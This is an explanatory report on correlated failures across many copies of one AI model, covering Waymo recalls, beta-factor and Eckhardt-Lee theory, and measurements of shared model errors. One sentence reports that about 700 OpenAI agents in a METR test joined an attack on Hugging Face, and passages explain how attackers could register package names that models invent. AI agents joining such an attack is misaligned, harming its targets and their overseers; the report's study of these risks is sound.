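# Correlated failures across many copies of one AI model acting at machine speed

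## What it means for many copies of one model to fail together

In November 2026 three driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove into the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to the state regulator's statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Later that month Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars (Wilkins 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*) because the weakness was in the driving software, not in those three cars.

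Failures are correlated when several units fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. AI is unusually exposed to this. Training a large model takes months and a lot of money, but the finished model is a file that its owner can run on as many computers as the budget allows. Thousands or millions of copies may therefore be working at once for unrelated organizations, all with the same weaknesses. The copies also sometimes act faster than the people responsible for them can follow.

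### Copies, agents and shared flaws

A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Shared weights make copies alike, but copies can behave differently. A firm that uses a model to answer customers' letters gives it different instructions from a firm that uses it to write software, and each copy sees its own inputs. Most systems also choose each word partly at random from a set of likely candidates, so two copies with identical instructions and inputs can still give different answers.

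An agent is a copy that takes actions, through software tools or a vehicle, rather than only producing text. A developer turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its outputs (runs a command, sends an email, edits a file) and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, also counts self-driving cars as agents, since they observe and act. A reader may catch an error in text before it has any effect, but an agent may already have deleted a file or driven a car in among road workers by the time anyone looks.

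The agent population of a model is all the agents running on it at a given time, whoever operates them. A population can form without anyone planning it. If a bank and a hospital rent the same model, their agents belong to one population, though the bank and the hospital may not know it.

A shared flaw is a weakness present in every copy because it lies in the weights, the code or a common setting. A trigger is the event or input that turns the flaw into a failure. In June 2026, Waymo reported such a flaw to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its cars might "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones", in part because the software gave the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards. The flaw is present on every trip but has no effect until the car meets a coned-off lane, which is the trigger. Some shared flaws would not be mistakes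 in a single copy, such as a rule to retry after exactly thirty seconds, which can cause problems when ten thousand copies retry at once.

### Common causes, contagion and feedback

When a fuse blows, every lamp on the circuit goes out because the same cause affects each one directly, not because one lamp affects another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They also call it a common-mode failure when the units fail in the same way, as the lamps do.

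In contagion, a failure spreads from one unit to another through whatever contacts they have, as a cold does in an office when colleagues catch it from one another.

In a crowded restaurant, people at each table speak up to be heard over the others, which makes the room louder, so they speak up again. This is feedback through a shared environment, because each table responds to the noise and adds to it without communicating directly with any other table. In larger systems, the shared thing may be a price, which falls when many people sell and so leads more people to sell. It may also be the load on a power grid, which shifts to the remaining lines when one line drops out and may overload them.

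One way to tell these cases apart is to consider what would have happened without the first unit to fail. The other lamps would still have gone out. The people in the office would have stayed healthy, at least until someone else came in with a cold. Removing any one table from the restaurant would have made little difference, but with half as many tables the evening might have been quiet.

An observer can easily miss the difference between cars that make the same mistake separately and cars that copy one another. In April 2024 six Waymo cars got stuck on a closed road leading to a Highway 101 on-ramp in San Francisco. By the company's account, in The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), one car had pulled over in a coned-off area and other vehicles followed it in. This was contagion, and it cannot have depended entirely on shared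 software, because some of those vehicles had human drivers. The three cars near Burlingame may each have misjudged the cones separately, or two of them may have followed the first. The regulator's statement, as CBS News reported it, does not settle which happened. Better cone recognition would address separate misjudgements, but a car that takes the vehicle in front as proof of an open road needs a different fix.

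Real events often combine a common cause, feedback and contagion. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, rising interest rates had cut the value of the long-dated bonds that it and many other banks held (a common cause). The bank sold bonds at a loss as its deposits shrank, and news of the loss led to more withdrawals (feedback). Its depositors, many of them start-ups with the same investors, warned one another to get out (contagion). According to the Federal Reserve's later review, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

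A flaw shared by copies of an AI model can worsen contagion and feedback as well as common-cause failures. A misleading message that got past one copy is more likely than usual to get past the next, so contagion spreads more easily. Copies that read a falling price the same way will tend to sell at the same time, so the feedback is stronger. How much stronger depends on how alike the copies are in practice, which has to be measured.

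### Where the idea comes from

The methods for analysing such failures come largely from nuclear engineering. A reactor has redundant pumps and generators because they are very unlikely to all break at once, provided they break independently. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around a bundle of cables. The fire disabled several of the plant's emergency cooling systems together because their cables ran through the same space. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in final form later that year, included common-mode failures in its estimates of accident odds, and later analysts made these estimates more systematic.

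In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had fitted the same part to each engine without its rubber seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed. Having three engines protected the passengers against a fault in one, but gave them little protection against a mistake that the mechanics had repeated on all three in one night. When aviation safety engineers assess a new aircraft design, they now routinely carry out a common-cause analysis, looking for anything that supposedly separate systems share, such as a location, a supply or a design error.

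In 2003 Daniel Geer and six other computer security specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, which argued that because nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's operating system, an attack that worked on one would work on nearly all. They called this a monoculture, the farming term for land planted with a single crop, which a single blight can ruin. They worried mostly about contagion, since worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) had spread that summer through a flaw common to Windows computers. The usual reply, which has some force, was that uniform systems are cheaper to maintain and one patch fixes them all. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, observing that keeping them different from one another takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation, which is why building every agent on one model is the norm.

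AI safety researchers took up both lines of thought. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, Usman Anwar and colleagues (2024) warned that agents built on the same few foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses) could inherit the same vulnerabilities and so fail in correlated ways. Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) included this risk in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broader catalogue of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. They discuss correlated failure among similar agents as an effect of the networks that connect them, and feedback loops separately, as a source of instability.

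In the Gradient Institute's report, Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for the correlated weaknesses of agents built on the same or similar models, which can let one hostile instruction or unfamiliar situation defeat all of them. They distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents persuade one another of an error, and from cascades, in which one agent bases its work on another's mistake. Monoculture is present as soon as someone specifies the system, before any agent sends a message. In their hypothetical example, five agents do different jobs in a fraud-detection system, all fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) from one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents miss it, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. Their agreement is very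 weak evidence because it comes from the shared model rather than from five independent judgements.

That report covers only agents inside one organisation, where somebody controls how every agent is set up. Nobody controls the setup of both the bank's agents and the hospital's, which makes the broader problem harder to see and manage.

Much of this literature relies on an analogy with machinery, which is imperfect in two opposite ways. Pumps of the same make differ slightly in manufacture and wear, whereas copies of a model have identical weights, so copies should be more prone to common failure. But pumps in one plant do the same job under the same conditions, while copies may receive entirely different instructions and inputs, and a flaw does no harm unless an input triggers it. The history of reactors cannot show which difference matters more.

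### What speed adds

If a thousand clerks at an insurance company receive the same wrong rule for calculating payments, and each handles forty claims a day, the company will have 40,000 wrong payments to correct by evening. By then a customer may have complained, or a clerk may have questioned the rule. If a thousand copies of a model receive the same rule, and each handles a claim every ten seconds, they will make 360,000 wrong payments in the first hour. Each error costs the same as before, but many more accumulate before the first complaint arrives.

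AI models act at machine speed when they act faster than a person can notice, understand and respond. This lets harm pile up, and it means early failures can't serve as a warning for later ones, as they usually do when failures are slow. It also matters whether the actions can be undone, since the insurer can recover most of its money with effort, but nobody can recall a leaked file.

Central control partly compensates for correlated failure, because one order can stop an entire fleet. On the day in November when California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, the company suspended freeway rides in every market where it sold them, from Miami to Phoenix (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). No one could retrain every human taxi driver in five metropolitan areas in a day. But someone must first notice the failure and decide to stop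 the fleet. The regulator told Kelety that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, nearly six months earlier, so a fleet can also keep failing slowly and visibly while people work on a repair that proves inadequate.

### How many copies run at once

Public counts are scarce. One of the firmest comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published figures on its own use of them in September 2026. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*; Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000". A much smaller number drew attention two years earlier. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described a safety tester at Anthropic who, in late 2024,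 launched a thousand copies of an AI program with one click, each instructed to break into a simulated target. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one comes from a single test and the other from ordinary work, but they give an idea of how routine large numbers have become.

The 30,000 are not strictly an agent population, because the figure leaves out every agent that Anthropic's customers run and may include agents on several versions of Claude.

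Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. That averages about 370 a second over the month, so a fault that affected all of these agents and went unnoticed for ten minutes would have affected about 220,000 decisions. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Human review comes much later and covers around 50 high-priority cases a week, out of about 225 million decisions. At this pace, only software could respond to a fast common failure while it was happening. All the agents share the monitor, so a fault in it would affect all of them, whatever model each was running.

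Outside Anthropic, the evidence of how many copies are running is indirect. By mid-2026 Claude Code, the company's programming agent, was making 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 4.5% of all public commits there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The number of copies can't be inferred from this count of actions, because one agent may make a single commit in an afternoon and another may make fifty.

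Robotaxis are easier to count than AI agents. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and nearly 3,900 in June 2026, according to CBS News, before recalling 4,400 in November. It could identify the recalled cars because it owns its whole fleet and knows what software each car runs, according to its June filing with NHTSA. A company that rents a language model to the public doesn't own the agents its customers build or know what software each one runs, though it can presumably see how many sessions are open at a given moment.

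## How shared flaws change the odds of large failures

Suppose a million copies of one model are running, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, 100 copies will fail per day. Correlation between failures doesn't change this average, which is the sum of the copies' individual chances of failing, but it does change how the failures are spread across days.

If the copies fail independently, the number of failures stays close to the average almost every day. The standard deviation is 10, so about two days in three bring between 90 and 110 failures, and a day with 200 essentially never happens. If the copies share a flaw whose trigger always reaches all of them at once, none fail on 9,999 days out of 10,000, and about once in 27 years all million fail on the same day.

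Over several centuries, the two populations would have about the same number of failures. A company that pays a fixed sum for each failure, and can always afford to, has no reason to prefer either. Correlation matters because harm often grows faster than the number of failures that happen at once. A repair team that can handle 500 faulty copies a day can easily deal with 100, but would need more than five years to clear a million.

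### The effective number of copies

Real copies fall between these extremes, with a pairwise correlation ρ between 0 (independent) and 1 (identical). If each copy fails with probability p, then once one copy has failed, the probability that a particular other copy has failed too is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 0.0101, so even this small correlation makes a copy about a hundred times more likely than usual to fail when another one has.

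The effect on a large population is greater still, because there are so many pairs. The variance of the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation) is np(1 − p) for n independent copies. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, since each copy now tends to fail along with each of the n − 1 others. Dividing the number of copies by this multiplier gives the effective number of independent copies:

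n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a million copies whose failures have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.01, the variance of the share that fail is about 10,000 times what it would be if they failed independently. The effective number of copies is about 100, so the share that fail varies from day to day as much as it would among 100 independent copies. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people in each village, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

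| Pairwise correlation ρ | Effective number of independent copies | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | about 9,900 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | about 10,000 |

The average is 100 failures a day in every row. Since a day can't have fewer than zero failures, a standard deviation of 1,000 has to come from rare days with thousands of failures. Adding copies does little to smooth this out, because the effective number of independent copies can't exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and a million to about 100.

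### The beta factor

Safety engineers face a smaller version of this problem whenever they install backups. Suppose three AI checkers review each payment before it goes out, and each has a 0.01 probability of missing a bad one. If they fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

In 1975 Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a simple way to allow for common causes in redundant safety systems, which became known as the beta factor model. It divides a unit's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A share β comes from common causes that disable every unit at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect only that unit. The probability that all m units fail is then roughly

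βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^m

With β = 0.1, the chance that a common cause makes all three checkers fail is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that all three fail by coincidence adds less than one in a million. The total is about 0.001, a thousand times the chance for independent checkers.

Adding checkers beyond the second would hardly help. A second checker cuts the probability of a miss from 0.01 to about 0.0011, a third brings it to 0.0010, and a hundred would leave it there. To lower it further, the company would have to improve the checkers or make them less alike.

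Nuclear engineers adopted the method largely because it needs little data. Common-cause failures are so rare that a single plant seldom has enough of them in one kind of pump or valve to estimate their frequency directly. Estimates of β turned out to be fairly similar for very different kinds of equipment, so engineers could take β from industry-wide records and combine it with a failure rate for the specific equipment. AI agents have no comparable history, so any β for them is a guess until someone measures it.

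The method is also crude because it treats every common cause as disabling all the units, while plant records include events that disabled only some. Engineers found it accurate enough, if slightly pessimistic, for up to three or four redundant units, and too pessimistic beyond that. The all-or-nothing assumption fits a million copies of a model poorly, since copies with different instructions will not all respond to a trigger in the same way. Some later methods treat a common cause as a shock, an event that arrives at random and acts on all the units at once. A lethal shock makes every unit fail, while a nonlethal shock gives each unit some chance of failing, so it may disable a few or most of them.

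### Inputs that are hard for every version

The beta factor summarizes joint failures but doesn't explain why they happen. Software engineers needed an explanation in the 1980s, when some hoped to make flight controls safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would run all the versions at once and act on the majority's answer. If the teams made unrelated mistakes, the versions would fail independently.

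Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the versions generally won't, even if the teams never speak to one another. They gave each possible input x a number θ(x), the proportion of all the programmers who might have taken the job whose version would fail on x. Now pick two versions at random. Both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the choice of one team has no bearing on the choice of the other. Averaging over all the inputs gives

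P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions of a program failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compared the versions to a pair of coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, and the probability is higher only because both are tossed under the same condition.

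For very reliable programs, shared flaws can make voting fail far more often than it would if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, the proportion of versions that fail on a given input, so they assumed values that seemed reasonable. No version would fail on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of versions would fail on each of the rest. The average version would then fail on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions voting together would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed θ, reaching that rate took seventeen versions. Five versions were about a hundred times more reliable than one, compared with more than a hundred thousand times under independence.

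Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of possible versions fail on some input, a majority of three randomly chosen versions fails on it 65% of the time, and a majority of twenty-one fails 83% of the time.

This theory fits copies of a language model better than it fitted programmers. When copies receive the same instructions and the same input, their answers differ only because of random sampling, so they are independent draws from one source. Here θ(x) is the proportion of answers to x that are wrong. A company that asks twenty-one copies and takes the majority answer will remove most errors on inputs that the model usually gets right, but will make errors more likely on inputs that it usually gets wrong.

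Across a wider population, the copies mostly receive different inputs, which affects the odds of a large failure as much as the flaw does. Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers a flaw, and each of a million copies receives one unrelated input a day. About 100 copies will then fail each day, independently of one another, even though all the copies are identical. Their failures become correlated only when something sends a triggering input to many copies at once.

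Small differences in input or internal state can keep identical programs from failing together. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, cites records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers whose machines ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The system survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because many faults appeared only in particular internal states that the two copies did not reach together. The review also cites an experiment by Ammann and Knight in which a program that had failed on one input tried again on a slightly altered one. The probability that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Data on how much inputs vary therefore can't determine how correlated a population's failures will be without some knowledge of the flaw.

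Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions written by different methods, each with its own θ. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both versions and negative if inputs hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that half the documents are invoices and half are letters, and that program A fails on 2% of invoices and no letters, while program B fails on 2% of letters and no invoices. Each program fails on 1% of documents, but they never fail together, so the pair is more reliable than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller presented this as a theoretical possibility. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had by then found joint failures in separately written programs, which was evidence that the covariance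 is usually positive.

The covariance also matters when one AI system checks another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the theory to AI models that write software and others that look for flaws in it. Suppose the writer introduces a flaw in 5% of tasks and the checker's chance of missing a flaw, averaged over all tasks, is 20%. If their failures were independent, 1% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. But if the writer makes all its mistakes on the hardest tenth of tasks, and the checker misses 80% of the flaws there, 4% of tasks end with an undetected flaw.

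The ratio between the two figures is 4 in this example. Ghanem proposed measuring it by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the checker's misses are independent of the writer's errors. The ratio should be higher if the writer and the checker come from the same model or learned from the same public code, since both will tend to treat the same faulty patterns as normal. Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis when writing, defending and testing all share one source, because nobody has yet measured all three together.

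### What a clean test can miss

Testing is the obvious way to find out how often a model fails. If each test has probability p of producing a failure, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 1% gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence that the true rate is below p, which is about 4.6/p. Littlewood and colleagues give figures of 4,600 failure-free tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 46,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. They add that the test cases must resemble those that will occur in use.

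Testing copies for a short time can put a limit on their average failure rate, but it doesn't show how many may fail together. Suppose each of a million copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and engineers test 1,000 of them for one day. If the copies fail independently, there is a 90% chance that the engineers will see no failures. If the copies all fail together or not at all, the chance is 99.99%. The population that can fail all at once is therefore more likely to pass the test. Testing all million copies for a day would widen the gap, because the independent population would have about 100 failures while the correlated one would almost certainly have none.

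Testing more copies under the same conditions gives the engineers no more evidence about how often all the copies fail together, because the day's conditions decide the result for every copy. The engineers would need to vary the conditions. If they only waited, they would need 46,000 days without a total failure, or about 126 years, to be 99% confident that one happens on fewer than one day in 10,000.

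Testing makes each version more reliable but can also make the versions more alike. If developers put several versions through the same tests and fix every flaw they find, only the flaws those tests cannot detect remain. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to this process.

Scale brings a separate problem, which arises even without correlation. If a behaviour has probability p on each occasion, the probability of seeing it at least once in N independent occasions is

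1 − (1 − p)^N

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each independent occasion, the chance that it occurs at least once is 0.1% after a thousand occasions, 63% after a million and more than 99.99% after ten million. Anthropic's internal agents were making about 225 million decisions a week in August 2026, so a behaviour with a probability of one in ten million per decision would have occurred about 22 times a week.

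If the copies always fail together, the chance of at least one failure on a given day stays at p, the chance that a single copy fails, however many copies there are. Compared with independent failures, correlated failures make at least one failure less likely and a mass failure more likely. Correlation may therefore be preferable when even one failure would be disastrous, such as leaking a dangerous recipe.

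In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Anthropic, tried to predict rare behaviours before a model's release. At that stage, developers have tested the model on hundreds or thousands of queries but expect it to answer billions. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply occasionally, so the researchers first put the same query to a model many times. They called the proportion of bad answers the query's elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer from asking each once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the formula above with a different p for each query.

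Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than the test did. Jones and colleagues converted each query's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten worst queries in a test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

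Most of the experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals or biological agents. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer, which could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one, were less accurate. Using 1,000 test queries, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

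These forecasts are useful because an ordinary test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. However, Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and extending the line from a thousand queries to a billion would go a thousand times beyond that. They also assumed that queries after release come from the same mix as those in the test, and noted that attackers may adapt. The method can't forecast a trigger that reaches many copies at once, because such a trigger suddenly changes the mix.

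### Limits of ρ and β

ρ and β are averages, and very different populations can have the same values. A million copies with p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01 might have no failures on 99 days out of 100 and then, on the hundredth, suffer a nonlethal shock that makes 10,000 of them fail. Or about 99 unrelated copies might fail on every ordinary day, with a lethal shock disabling all million about once in 2,700 years. Both populations have 100 failures a day on average, a standard deviation of about 1,000 and an effective number of about 100. A company could prepare for the 10,000 failures by hiring more staff, but to prepare for the lethal shock it would need a way to work without the model.

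The company would also have trouble telling which kind of population it had. If all 10,000 copies failed together about every hundred days, three years of records would include about eleven such days, enough for a rough estimate of ρ. If a shock that made every copy fail came only once every few thousand years, the same records would almost certainly show about 99 failures a day, give or take 10, and an analyst would conclude that ρ was close to zero.

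Correlations estimated in calm periods can also rise sharply under stress. Before 2007, American lenders and rating agencies estimated how closely mortgage defaults in different states moved together, using data from decades in which house prices had not fallen nationwide. When prices fell across the country, defaults rose in many states at once, and investments that had relied on regional variety lost much of their value. The same mistake is possible with AI copies. In an ordinary week they receive mostly unrelated inputs, so their failures look independent, but that measurement is a poor guide to a day when the same unfamiliar input reaches all of them.

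Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failure, since the chance of failing together varies by input. They therefore used θ(x), which has a value for every input. If a company knows only that ρ is 0.01 for its customer-service agents, it can't tell whether they fail together on refund requests in Portuguese or on messages with damaged attachments, so it doesn't know what to fix. The company could find out by estimating θ(x), but only for the kinds of input that someone has thought to try.

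## How similarly copies of a model err, as measured

Copies of a model don't all behave the same way, even though their weights are identical. The testing group METR reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during a test in July 2026 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The most direct way to measure how alike copies are is to give one model the same task many times and see whether it repeats its mistakes.

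### Repeated runs of one model

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open-source models recommended didn't exist.

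A package name that one copy invents once does little harm, because the download fails. If many copies invent the same name, an attacker can register it, upload malicious code under it and wait for people to install it. In a follow-up test described by the security company Socket, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name, ten times each. The name came back every time in 43% of cases and more than once in 58%.

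Another 42% of the names came back at most once, and only 15% fell in between. Two copies given one of these prompts will therefore usually both make the mistake or both avoid it, and an average repetition rate would describe few of the prompts well. Random sampling protects a population of copies against a model's occasional mistakes, but not against those it makes every time. Because the test covered only prompts that had already produced a mistake, it measures how likely other copies are to repeat a mistake, not how often copies make mistakes.

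Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same rate as the better commercial models two years earlier. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the experiment shows that models still invent package names, but not whether they repeat the same invented names as often.

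Models also repeat themselves when no answer is wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reported that answers to open-ended requests are similar both across runs of the same model and across different models. In one example, the researchers asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time. They described the answers as falling into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

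Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 more recent models. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Only 14% mentioned a weaver, fewer than mentioned a sculptor or a pickpocket, and dozens contained rarer images. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected from 43 models, 90% used the river and 3% the weaver. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two groups. A population of copies that answered this way would be more uniform than one split evenly between two ideas, although time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

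Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to how the original study measured similarity. It counted two answers as converging if their similarity score passed 0.8, and compared this with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. When they compared answers to one request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed 0.8. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody asked a group of people the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining similarity is specific to models.

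It is also unclear how much varying the instructions makes copies differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request reliably made the answers more varied. But a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues found that changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not solve the problem of a model writing similar programs, according to a summary in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Writing metaphors and writing programs are different tasks, and a company that relies on varied instructions to keep its copies from acting alike would need to check that they do so for its own task.

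### Many programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment is still the standard test of whether separately written programs fail together. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked without contacting one another. After passing 200 tests, each program ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if they failed independently, and later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

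In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus replaced the students with AI agents. They used 23 models, running in five programming tools, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On each of the million inputs, a program counted as failing if any part of its output differed from that of a reference program the researchers had written and checked.

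Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. From the failure rates of the others, the researchers calculated that two or more programs would fail together on about 115 inputs if failures were independent. The actual number was 429, which is 29 standard deviations higher. This comparison understates how alike some of the programs were, because most of the 115 expected joint failures come from chance overlaps with one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The Rust programs, none of which was nearly as bad, had 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected if they failed independently.

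Nearly all the joint failures occurred on the same 419 inputs. The counts of matching pairs that Ron and colleagues report imply that sixteen programs (eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal) failed on these inputs and no others. Different tools and models had produced the programs.

Most of these programs shared one mistake. Part of the specification asks whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter will contain them. The programs therefore sometimes rejected points that would fit. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the entry test did little to remove this flaw.

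The maker of the tool seems to have mattered more than the programming language. None of the eleven programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test had any failures, while each of the other four tools produced some that failed. But eleven programs from a few related models is a small sample. Ron and colleagues also wrote only one program with each combination, so the experiment doesn't show how much copies of a single model would differ.

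Ron and colleagues also let programs vote in threes, trying all 17,296 possible groups. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but much of the gain comes from outvoting the one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Whenever two of the sixteen similar programs shared a group, they outvoted the third on the 419 inputs.

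### Different models, same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons among far more models. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each, the average was 60%, compared with a third if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on 12,032 other questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

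Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. But models from different companies could also make the same errors. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a firm would have gained almost nothing by buying one to check the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

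In two studies, different models mostly invented different package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct names were each invented by only one model. In Churilov's newer set, any two models shared between 17% and 34% of the names that either one invented. Two Anthropic models shared only 18%, while a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model shared 34%.

Counting each distinct name once hides how often models use the names they share. All five models invented the same 104 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, or fewer than 5%. But those 104 names made up 2,699 of the 6,363 occasions on which a model named a package that didn't exist, or 42%. The models are therefore much more alike in the mistakes they make often than in the full range of mistakes they can make. An attacker would care about the frequent mistakes, although the registries don't let outsiders claim some of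 the 104 names.

Errors seem to be much more correlated in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

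These correlations are hard to interpret because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All the models are scored against the same outcomes, which pushes their errors in the same direction even if their forecasts are unrelated. If two people each answered every question with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, and half of the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.99. Better evidence of a shared weakness is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

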